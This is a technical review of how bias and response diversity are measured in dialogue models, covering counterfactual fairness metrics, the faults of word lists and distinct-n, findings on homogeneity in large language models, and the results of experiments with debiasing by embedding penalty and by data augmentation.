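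Liu, Wang and colleagues separate gender differences that a reply should keep from those that express prejudice. They class "actress" as an unbiased gender feature in "she is an actress and famous for her natural beauty", and "jealous" as a biased one in "I'm sure she's a little jealous", a reply to a message about a woman who wished she could step onto a sports court. In practice, they identify unbiased sentences by removing any that are offensive, that are strongly positive or negative, or that contain career or family words. This filter would remove "she is a good engineer" but keep the sentence about the actress, though praising women for their looks is a familiar stereotype. They acknowledge that other researchers could extend the definition with more words or other aspects of a reply.

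### Comparing whole distributions

A stricter standard compares the replies to each pair of messages separately. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the sentence "My friend is a baker, and we…" 1,000 times, did the same with "an accountant" in place of "a baker", and scored the sentiment of every continuation from 0 to 1. The continuations about the baker tended to be more positive.

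One could compare the share of positive continuations, but then someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as positive. Huang and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging the gap over every possible threshold τ between 0 and 1:

W = average over τ of |p(S > τ) − p(S′ > τ)|

S and S′ are the sentiment scores for the two versions of the text. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is the smallest average change in score that would make the sets the same. If the sets are the same size, one can compute W by sorting each set, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the absolute differences between the pairs.

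Suppose four replies about a man all score 0.5, while four about a woman score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both sets average 0.5. On VADER's scale the scores for the woman correspond to −0.6 and 0.6, so Liu and colleagues would count none of the eight replies as positive or negative and would find no gap. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3, because every score has to move by 0.3 to turn one set into the other.

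The distance for the baker and the accountant was 0.13. By chance alone, two samples of 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 typically differ by about 0.014, so 0.13 is far more than noise. Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment if the distance stays below a chosen limit ε for every swap. They note that their definition differs from the usual one, which relies on a causal model of how the data arose. In such a model, changing a person's gender may also change other facts about the person, whereas Huang and colleagues change only the words.

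They report individual fairness, the average distance over all pairs of parallel texts, and group fairness, the average distance between each group's scores and everyone's scores. Only the pairwise average would reveal a model that is rude about women in sport and about men in childcare. Under deterministic decoding, each message has one reply, so the distance for a pair is the absolute difference between the two scores. The average of these distances is never smaller than the parity gap on the same score, because positive and negative differences cannot cancel.

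A pairwise standard also leaves less room for different replies. Requiring a distance of zero for every pair on every possible measurement would force the model to give both messages in a pair the same distribution of replies. If the standard covers only sentiment, "Good for him!" and "She earned it!" are acceptable as long as their scores are close. How similar the replies must be therefore depends on how many measurements the standard covers and whether gaps may cancel across messages.

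Replies about two groups can meet the stricter standard and still be equally bad or equally absurd. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the group word is completely fair by their measure, so they also check whether the text remains relevant to the prompt. The distance also doesn't show which group receives the worse text. Sheng and colleagues criticize measures of this kind because a single value can hide historical inequalities between groups. Liu and colleagues' signed gaps at least show which group is worse off.

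### Race measured through dialect

Liu and colleagues call their groups "white people" and "black people", but a footnote explains that they mean races who use standard English and African American English. Their test replaces expressions in one dialect with equivalents in the other, such as "this" with "dis" or "friend" with "homie". When a user asked what was with "this music", the retrieval model replied with a boast about a karaoke band. When the wording was "dis music", it selected a reply discussing a song about drugs and strippers.

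The test therefore puts a Black user who writes standard English in the white group, and it doesn't measure how a model treats messages that mention Black people in standard English. How a model treats the dialect still matters. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that African American English is inseparable from its speakers, who are mainly Black people in the United States. Schools, landlords and courts often penalize them for how they speak. A model that answers the dialect with more insults adds to this treatment, even without information about the user's race.

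It is less clear that the test messages are in African American English. The dialect has its own grammar, but the procedure only replaces words in sentences written by other people. Its word list pairs "cold" with "brick", so "I have a cold" becomes "I have a brick". It also reverses "po po" and "police", putting the slang term on the standard side. An odd reply to a garbled message is not evidence of prejudice. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found unnatural sentences, mismatched pairs and other faults in four tests built from paired sentences. In samples from those tests, the share of pairs without faults ranged from 0% to 58%. They did not examine Liu and colleagues' messages, but they expect similar faults wherever researchers build such pairs.

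The measuring tools can also be biased towards standard English. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues cite findings that toxicity detectors rate tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. If the model replies to dialect in dialect, some of the gap in offensive replies may come from the classifier. Liu and colleagues did not check this. Huang and colleagues scored their texts with three sentiment tools because any one of them might be biased. One tool, which only counts positive and negative opinion words, is less accurate but has learned no associations with groups.

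### How word lists affect the results

The lists of pleasant and unpleasant words overlap with the list that defines race. "Sick", "ill" and "mad" are on the unpleasant list, but the race list includes "sick" and "ill" as African American English for "cool", and "mad" for "a lot". A model that answers "that's sick" with "so sick" adds an unpleasant word to its count, even though both speakers are expressing approval. The pleasant list contains "friend", "family" and "rich", but not "homie", "blood" and "balling", the dialect words that the race list pairs with them. Echoing the user's vocabulary would therefore produce gaps in both counts in the direction that Liu and colleagues found. They did not measure how much of the gap arises this way.

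In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on bias and found that the choice of list can change the result. They measured how closely several lists of female words were associated with unpleasantness in word vectors trained on book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for history and biography. They also question words such as "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer" on a list meant to represent unpleasantness. All four are on the unpleasant list of Liu and colleagues, so "I'm sorry about your cancer" counts against the model just as an insult would.

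The family list is skewed toward women, since it includes "maternal", "pregnant" and "fiancee" but not "paternal" or "fiance". These words are too rare to explain a gap of 62% in the sequence-to-sequence model, but they show how easily a list can include the stereotype it is supposed to detect.

Some gender swaps also change how polite the message is. "Spinster" is more insulting than "bachelor", and "witch" is more insulting than "wizard", so a ruder reply may be a response to the ruder word. Other swaps make the message implausible, so a surprised reply to "he is pregnant" need not be sexist.

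There is no agreed remedy for these problems. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that researchers justify their measures by intuition, experiment or theory, and that there is no standard for how much evidence a measure needs. Huang and colleagues consider ideal behaviour difficult to specify and say that law or regulators might define it. Their method is meant to work with whatever specification someone provides.

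### Which people the test covers

The gender test covers only men and women. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work and consider it straightforward to add other genders. The formula extends easily, and Huang and colleagues apply their measure to 29 occupations by averaging over all 406 pairs. Adding words for other genders is harder, because replacing "he" with "they" in "he is late" requires changing the verb, "they" may refer to several people, and nouns such as "waiter" and "waitress" often have no third form. Testing gender and race separately also misses bias against a combination of the two, such as stereotypes about Black women.

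The two tests measure the treatment of different kinds of people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person speaking and the person addressed. In the gender test, "he" and "she" refer to someone the user mentions, while in the race test "dis" is part of the user's own writing. The gender data therefore mostly show that dialogue systems reply less kindly to messages about women, whoever sends them, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems talk to women in a less friendly way than to men.

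Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' paper as an example of vague motivation. In the 2019 version, Liu and colleagues wrote that discriminatory behaviour harms "the user experience", without explaining in that passage which users it harms or how. In a later version, they wrote instead that the behaviour can offend underprivileged groups of users, which is more specific. A woman may well take offence at hostile remarks about other women, but the gender test does not measure whether the model is more hostile to her than to a man who sends the same message.

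Liu, Wang and colleagues explicitly limit their work to bias about the person spoken about, which they consider the most common form of gender bias in dialogue. It can occur even when the system has no information about the user. However, the person spoken about can't always be treated separately from the sender. When the procedure changes "my husband is late again" to "my wife is late again", it probably also changes what a reader would assume about the sender.

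## What response diversity means and how it is measured

A dialogue model can be repetitive in several ways, and merging the vectors of paired words directly causes only one of them. Researchers use "diversity" for at least four properties:

- Lexical diversity is how varied the words are across a whole set of replies. A model that answers most messages with "I don't know" has little of it.
- Difference between groups is how far the replies to parallel contexts differ. Response convergence is the loss of this difference.
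- Variety per message is how much the replies differ when someone sends the same message several times. Under deterministic decoding there is none, however the designer trained the model.
- Variety across users and models is how much the replies differ when many people make similar requests, perhaps to different systems.

Liu and colleagues conflated two of these properties when they warned that similar replies to both groups may reduce diversity. The replies to "he" and "she" can become identical while the words across all replies stay as varied as before.

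### Counting different words

The usual measure of lexical diversity in dialogue research is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of words generated. It became popular because dialogue models tend to produce replies that fit almost any message, such as "Me too".

Suppose two models receive the same four messages:

| Message | Reply of model 1 | Reply of model 2 |
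|---|---|---|
| He bought a boat | That is great news | That is great news |
| She bought a boat | That is so strange | That is great news |
| He joined a choir | That is so strange | That is so strange |
| She joined a choir | That is great news | That is so strange |

Model 1 produced 16 words, six of them different ("that", "is", "great", "news", "so", "strange"), so distinct-1 is 6/16 = 0.375. There are five different two-word sequences ("that is", "is great", "great news", "is so", "so strange"), so distinct-2 is 5/16, or about 0.31. Some researchers instead divide by the total number of two-word sequences, which is 12 here and gives about 0.42. Published distinct-2 scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

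Model 2 has the same scores because it produced the same replies the same number of times. Yet model 1 answered every message about a woman differently from its parallel message about a man, while model 2 gave both messages in each pair the same reply. Scoring each group separately doesn't reveal this difference either, since the score is 6/8 = 0.75 for both groups in both models. To detect response convergence, a researcher has to compare the two replies in each pair, for example by counting how many pairs are identical.

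### Faults of distinct-n

The toy example also shows the metric's best-known fault, which is that the score tends to fall as the amount of text grows. Distinct-1 was 0.75 for two replies and 0.375 for four, although the four were no more repetitive in style. Every additional word increases the denominator, but only a new word increases the numerator. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem to psychologists who used the same ratio in the 1940s to study children's speech and found that a child's score fell as the child talked more.

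Heaps' law, a rule of thumb, estimates how much distinct-1 falls as a text gets longer. As *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) states it, a text of N words contains about K × N^β different words, where K and β are constants. Dividing by N gives a distinct-1 of about K × N^(β−1). If β is 0.5, a text ten times as long has about 3.2 times as many different words, so its distinct-1 is less than a third as high.

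Two papers on the same kind of model show how misleading this can be. The original sequence-to-sequence model of Liu and colleagues averaged 0.193% across distinct-1 and distinct-2 on 300,000 messages about men. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, a model of the same design, trained on the same Twitter data, scored 0.760% on distinct-1 and 2.904% on distinct-2, an average of 1.83%, on a test set of 10,405 messages. The second average is more than nine times as high, but the test set was 29 times smaller. The messages also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap, but the higher average doesn't mean that the second model's responses were nine times as varied.

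Liu, Sabour and colleagues propose a correction, the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). Instead of dividing the number of different words N by the total number of words C, they divide it by the number of different words that C random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average. For a vocabulary of V equally likely words, this gives

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

EAD was tested on ten dialogue models whose replies people had rated for diversity. On a dataset of everyday conversations, its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, the figures were 0.65 and 0.62. Two of the models had the same distinct-1 score on the everyday conversations, but one model's replies averaged 8.7 words and the other's 9.9. The model with the longer replies scored higher on both EAD and the human ratings.

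The correction is less useful for these dialogue models. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that on Twitter data EAD still falls as texts get longer. It also stops correcting for size on very large test sets. If 300,000 replies average ten words, three million random draws would almost certainly include every word in a vocabulary of 30,000. The denominator is then V, so EAD is the number of different words divided by a constant. A model that writes longer replies gets more chances to use a new word, so the bias now favours long replies instead of penalizing them. The simplest remedy is to compare samples with the same number of words from each model.

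Distinct-n also ignores how often each word occurs, a fault that *Neural Language Generation* (2020) points out. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, 99 of them "I don't know" and one "Penguins adore jazz". Its distinct-1 is 6/300 = 0.02, the same as if it had given each reply 50 times. Simpson's index, the probability that two words drawn at random are the same, distinguishes the two cases, with a value of 0.33 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

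Finally, distinct-n measures variety in wording, not meaning or quality. A model that output random words from the dictionary would score close to 1 on a small sample. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that, for this reason, researchers rarely rely on diversity measures alone. The survey also describes Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text overlaps with all the others, so a lower score means more diversity. Computing Self-BLEU for 300,000 replies would require comparing 45 billion pairs, and it too can miss a model that has collapsed onto a few outputs.

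### Diversity as a fairness measurement

Liu and colleagues use diversity to measure fairness as well as quality. Varied replies make a conversation more engaging, they argue, so a model that gives one group duller replies gives it a worse experience. Their diversity score is the average of distinct-1 and distinct-2:

| Model | Men | Women | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
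| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.193% | 0.190% | 0.232% | 0.221% |
| Retrieval | 3.183% | 2.424% | 4.927% | 4.301% |

Both groups have the same number of messages, so test-set size cannot explain these gaps, but reply length might. Liu and colleagues do not give average lengths. If the retrieval model's replies to messages about women contained as many different words and word pairs as its replies to messages about men, they would have to be 31% longer to produce the gap, and longer still if the extra text included any new words. Replies seem unlikely to differ that much in length when the messages differ only in words like "he" and "she", so the retrieval model probably did draw on a narrower range of sentences for women. In the sequence-to-sequence model, replies only 1.6% longer would explain the gap.

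The Z test does not work for these scores, but a permutation test would. A program goes through the pairs of parallel contexts, swapping each pair's replies between the groups with 50% probability, and then recalculates the gap. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

Response convergence closes this gap too, however dull the replies are.

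### How much variety convergence can remove

Information theory puts a limit on the loss. The entropy of a reply, written H, measures how unpredictable it is in bits. If the possible replies have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

Two equally likely replies have an entropy of one bit, four have two bits, and a reply that is certain has zero.

Let R be the reply, G the group that the message mentions, and X the rest of the message with the group words left blank. The variety that the group word contributes is the entropy of R when only X is known, minus its entropy when G is known as well:

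I(R; G | X) = H(R | X) − H(R | X, G)

This quantity is symmetric, so it is also the amount that the reply reveals about the group word. That cannot be more than there is to find out:

I(R; G | X) ≤ H(G | X) ≤ 1 bit

The last step holds because G has only two possible values. The limit is one bit if both groups are equally likely, as in a test with parallel contexts. If 90% of the messages of a certain kind are about men, the limit is 0.47 bits. For a message that mentions neither group, it is zero. A message about two people whose genders vary independently can carry one bit for each.

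Under deterministic decoding, the limit arises because there are at most two replies once the rest of the message is fixed, one for each group, and convergence turns them into one. If a model gave a different reply to each of the 600,000 messages in the test, a reply picked at random would have 19.2 bits of entropy. Complete convergence would leave 300,000 different replies, or 18.2 bits. The model would lose one bit out of about 19, and its replies to messages that differ in more than the group would remain as varied as before.

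When replies are sampled, the loss of diversity is usually even smaller. Suppose that after "he is" in some message the model gives "sweet", "funny" and "evil" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after "she is" it gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each set has an entropy of 1.49 bits. A model that cannot tell the two messages apart minimizes its training loss by predicting the average, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The difference of about 0.1 bit is the information the group word gave about the reply. After merging, the replies to each message no longer depend on gender and are slightly more varied.

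The one-bit limit applies to the reply given the rest of the message, not to variety across different messages. Suppose a model answers every message about a woman with "I don't know" but gives a specific reply to each message about a man. Convergence could leave it with either pattern for all these messages. If it always answers "I don't know", it loses far more than one bit overall, but it has also stopped responding to the rest of the message, which equal word vectors do not force it to do. A large fall in lexical diversity must therefore come from another effect of training, such as a penalty so strong that the model learns less about everything else.

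### Sameness in current language models

Research on large language models mostly concerns variety among replies to a single message and variety across models. These models usually sample their replies, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Word counts are a poor measure of whether those answers differ in substance.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts ideas rather than words. It tested 20 models on 1,100 requests that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers per request from each model. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on human judgments applies this criterion, and its labels matched people's on 79% of test pairs. The score, distinct_k, is the number of different answers among k samples and is unrelated to distinct-n.

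GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. Gemma 2 averaged 5.7 different answers with 2 billion parameters but 3.0 with 27 billion. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was the most varied model, at 6.7, but some of this variety was worthless, and the model scored below GPT-4o when the measure took quality into account. Zhang and colleagues also wrote eight answers themselves to each of 100 requests. These were more varied than most models' answers, although the writers all worked or studied at one institution.

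The best-known study of variety across models is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. They used another model to turn each answer into a vector, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

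Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point for these numbers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. In the original data, they found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The remaining effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

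Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the study has no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may just be reproducing a human habit. They tried to collect human answers but stopped because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. The models' answers were still highly concentrated, with "river" appearing in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those from 43 of the original models.

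According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett compared language models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. Together with the human answers in NoveltyBench, this result makes it likely that models are less varied than people on open-ended tasks, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

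Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures at once. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, D_between the distance between answers from two different models, and D_random the distance between randomly chosen answers. N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if their answers are no more alike than random ones. For whole-text vectors, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N is 0.91. For overlap in wording N was only 0.34. The models tend to say similar things in different words. With groups in place of models, the same formula could measure response convergence in a system that samples its replies, where counting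 identical pairs would miss most of it.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed, each model's answers became more similar to one another, while the differences between models grew. Researchers can therefore find that homogeneity increased or decreased, depending on whether they compare answers from the same model or from different models.

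### Causes other than debiasing

None of these studies used an embedding penalty, and much of the sameness they describe arises in training unrelated to bias. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a base model, and then train it further on example answers and with rewards for giving good answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers at each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used sentence vectors to compare the answers' meanings. Two versions trained on example answers ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, while a third, trained only with rewards, kept 93%. When the variety was lost depended on the training data. One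 version learned from the reasoning of two other models and lost 62% of its variety at the first stage. Further training on examples from more sources restored some of the lost variety.

Measuring only words would have shown a large gain in diversity on story prompts, even though the stories became more similar in meaning. For the version trained on reasoning, lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

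Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, look for the cause earlier in training. They trained a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the format but avoided the topics and comparisons under study. The model then favoured one comparison for four of the five topics they tested, which it could only have learned before this training. When they added a single example calling time a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the example for the model to adopt it. They conclude that later training reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has. This is compatible with the results for Olmo 3 if the first stage of training determines which answers a model favours and the later stages determine how strongly it favours them.

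Further training can also make a model unable to vary its answers on request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one more than 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning can similarly reduce variation across users. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system trained by reinforcement learning was supposed to find out what each user wanted from an explanation, but it asked eight people with different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

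Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the researchers could not classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's reasoning, not asking for variety.

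Comparing a debiased model with the same model trained on the same data without the penalty, using the same messages and the same decoding, shows how debiasing affects diversity. Low diversity in the debiased model alone is not evidence against the debiasing method, because the model may be repetitive even without debiasing.

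## What happened when dialogue models were trained with the penalty

Only two published experiments appear to have trained dialogue models with the embedding penalty, and four researchers worked on both. Each compared an original sequence-to-sequence model with one trained with the penalty and one trained with CDA.

### The first experiment

Liu and colleagues kept the design and settings of their original model, whose encoder and decoder are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common type of recurrent network, with 1,024 units per layer. They trained one new version with k = 0.5 on the same 2.58 million Twitter exchanges, and another on the enlarged CDA dataset without a penalty. They did not debias the retrieval model, because a designer can delete biased sentences from its list of candidates. Deleting sentences would remove insults but would not close the gap in family words, because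 that bias comes from choosing harmless replies, such as one about a wedding, more often for women.

The new models took the same fairness test as the original. For gender, the results were:

| Measurement | Original, men | Original, women | CDA, men | CDA, women | Penalty, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.76% | 40.10% | 35.82% | 37.35% | 22.98% |
| Positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 1.89% | 1.70% | 1.82% |
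| Negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 0.64% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

With the penalty, all five gaps are zero and all five p-values are 1.0. CDA cut the gap in offensive replies from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5 and almost closed the gap in negative replies, but the gap in positive replies doubled, from 0.09 points to 0.19. Liu and colleagues write that the remaining differences are no longer statistically significant, but their table gives p-values below 0.00001 for two of CDA's five gaps, those in offensive and positive replies.

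CDA did better on race:

| Measurement | Original, standard | Original, African American | CDA, standard | CDA, African American | Penalty, standard | Penalty, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 26.08% | 27.10% | 23.74% | 23.56% | 17.99% | 18.03% |
| Positive replies | 2.51% | 2.06% | 2.40% | 2.42% | 1.18% | 1.19% |
| Negative replies | 0.39% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 0.62% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
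| Pleasant words per 1,000 replies | 122.6 | 104.3 | 112.8 | 112.3 | 206.7 | 207.1 |
| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies | 80.8 | 134.0 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Neither method left a significant gap between the race groups, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty reduces bias better than CDA rests mainly on the gender results. CDA closed the gap between the race groups but made negative replies more common for both.

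With the penalty, the race gaps are nonzero but smaller than chance alone would usually produce. If the replies to the two groups were separate random draws from the same distribution, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The five p-values all lie between 0.699 and 0.965, and five independent p-values would all be 0.699 or higher only about once in 400 tries. The measurements overlap, so the real odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests that most pairs of messages received the same reply.

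Liu and colleagues warn that this convergence may reduce diversity, but they did not measure the effect in the first experiment. They reported a diversity score for the original models but not for the debiased ones, although they could have computed it from the replies they had already collected. They also didn't report how many pairs of replies were identical. Their warning about a trade-off therefore comes from reading the model's output.

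### Rates that moved for both groups

The penalty changed much more about the replies than the gaps between men and women. If the model had only stopped distinguishing the two, its rate of offensive replies for both should have been roughly their earlier average, about 38% when replies are sampled. The actual rate was 23%. Family words also fell by more than 90%, and negative replies by about 90%.

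Deterministic decoding may explain part of this. Suppose the original model receives two parallel messages, one about a man and one about a woman. For each, it gives a probability of 0.4 to an insult that fits only that gender and 0.35 to "I know right", so it replies to both with insults. A model with merged vectors predicts the average, which is 0.2 for each insult and 0.35 for "I know right", so it gives the harmless reply to both. Merging can therefore favour replies that suit either gender, which are often generic.

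This can't be the whole explanation, because the CDA model used almost as few career and family words, and CDA doesn't merge the genders. Swapping words also leaves about as many family words in the training data, since "dad" and "mom" are both on the family list, as are "husband" and "wife".

A more likely cause is that these models rely on a small set of stock replies, which changes with retraining. If one model often uses a sentence that the classifier labels offensive and another doesn't, their rates of offensive replies can differ by many points for reasons unrelated to fairness. This affects the gap between the groups less in a model with merged vectors, because it gives both groups the same stock replies.

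### The second experiment

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used both methods as baselines for their adversarial method. They tested only gender, halved the penalty weight to 0.25, and added the Reddit discussions of films. From about 2.26 million of these exchanges, they removed those with web links or more than 50 words in the message or reply, then randomly selected 500,000 of the rest for training. Each model replied to 30,000 pairs of parallel contexts. In each cell below, the first number is for messages about men and the second is for messages about women.

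| Measurement | Twitter, original | Twitter, CDA | Twitter, penalty | Reddit, original | Reddit, CDA | Reddit, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 17.5 / 22.3 | 30.8 / 32.1 | 24.1 / 24.1 | 21.3 / 27.3 | 38.3 / 52.9 | 48.1 / 48.1 |
| Positive replies (%) | 12.16 / 4.63 | 3.01 / 2.84 | 5.21 / 5.21 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 2.47 / 2.47 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.37 / 1.87 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
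| Career words per 1,000 replies | 13.6 / 1.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 202 / 138 | 321 / 797 | 402 / 402 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 31.7 / 149.9 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 2.1 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The penalty again removed the gaps between the groups almost entirely. On Reddit, each group had 14,417 offensive replies, 742 positive replies and 39 negative replies. On Twitter, the groups differed by two offensive replies and one positive reply.

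The penalty closed the gap in offensive replies between messages about men and women in every test, but it sometimes made offensive replies more common. With the penalty, the Reddit model's rate of offensive replies rose from 21.3% to 48.1% for messages about men and from 27.3% to 48.1% for messages about women. Across the 60,000 test messages, this amounts to about 14,000 more offensive replies. On Twitter, the rate also rose for both groups, though only slightly for women. In the first experiment, it had fallen.

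CDA also made offensive replies more common for both groups on both datasets, so the increase isn't unique to merged vectors. Its effect on the gaps between groups was inconsistent. On Twitter, CDA cut the gap in offensive replies from 4.8 points to 1.3 and left no other significant gap. On Reddit, it widened the gap in offensive replies from 6.0 points to 14.6 and reversed the gap in career words. The original Reddit model used more career words in replies about men, but after CDA, replies about women contained more than twice as many as replies about men.

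A rate of nearly 0.8 career words per reply suggests that a few stock sentences dominated the output for women. A CDA model can still distinguish "he" from "she", so under deterministic decoding it can produce one stock reply for men and another for women. A small difference in probability between two replies then becomes a large difference in how often users see them.

Some of the other failures look larger than they are because the gaps are relative. Liu, Wang and colleagues list CDA's gap in career words on Twitter as 149.3%, wider than the original model's 85.8%. But that gap is between about two career words in 30,000 replies about men and five in 30,000 replies about women, and it isn't significant.

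### What the replies looked like

Liu, Wang and colleagues show replies to two pairs of messages. In the first pair, someone complains that "he" or "she" "ain't cooking, that's the problem!" The original model called the man "a real one" and the woman "a bitch". The model trained with the penalty replied "I know right ?!?!" to both. This is a clear improvement, since nothing in the message justified the insult and the shared reply makes sense for either gender.

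In the second pair, about a sick child, the original model's reply expressed sympathy for the boy and called the girl a good person. With the penalty, the model replied "I don't think she is. I just don't think she is." to both messages. Merging can explain the wrong pronoun for the boy. The reply is also bad for the girl, even though the pronoun is right, because it seems to deny that she is ill. Merging doesn't explain why the reply contradicts the user or repeats itself.

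The CDA model also gave identical replies within each pair. It answered both complaints about cooking with "I'm not sure what you mean by that" and both messages about the sick child with "I'm so sorry. I'm so sorry." Liu, Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that both methods reduce bias crudely. But in the Reddit results, 52.9% of the CDA model's replies about women were offensive, compared with 38.3% of those about men, so it often gave different replies within a pair. The researchers selected the two pairs to illustrate their argument, so these examples can't show how often either model gave identical replies.

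The evidence that the penalty causes convergence is much stronger. With the penalty, the counts for the two genders match exactly or almost exactly on every gender measurement, in three trained models and on two kinds of text. Liu, Wang and colleagues also state that the replies to the two genders were almost identical. Neither paper reports the share of identical pairs, but these results, together with the proof that equal input vectors give equal replies, leave little doubt about convergence.

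### Diversity and quality on ordinary messages

The second experiment did measure lexical diversity, using distinct-1 and distinct-2. It also measured relevance with BLEU, a score for how many of a reply's words (BLEU-1) or short word sequences (BLEU-2 and BLEU-3) also occur in the reply that a person actually wrote. All values are percentages:

| Dataset and model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
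|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, original | 7.401 | 2.107 | 1.004 | 0.760 | 2.904 |
| Twitter, CDA | 7.150 | 1.875 | 0.803 | 0.376 | 1.278 |
| Twitter, penalty | 6.896 | 2.174 | 1.029 | 0.516 | 1.911 |
| Reddit, original | 11.918 | 2.735 | 0.823 | 0.158 | 0.514 |
| Reddit, CDA | 11.385 | 2.598 | 0.804 | 0.106 | 0.302 |
| Reddit, penalty | 12.040 | 2.832 | 0.833 | 0.227 | 0.834 |

With the penalty, both diversity scores, distinct-1 and distinct-2, fell by about a third on Twitter. On Reddit, distinct-1 rose by 44% and distinct-2 by 62%. Liu, Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that forcing similar responses for different genders "greatly degrades the diversity of the generated responses". That matches the drop on Twitter but contradicts the rise on Reddit, which they do not discuss.

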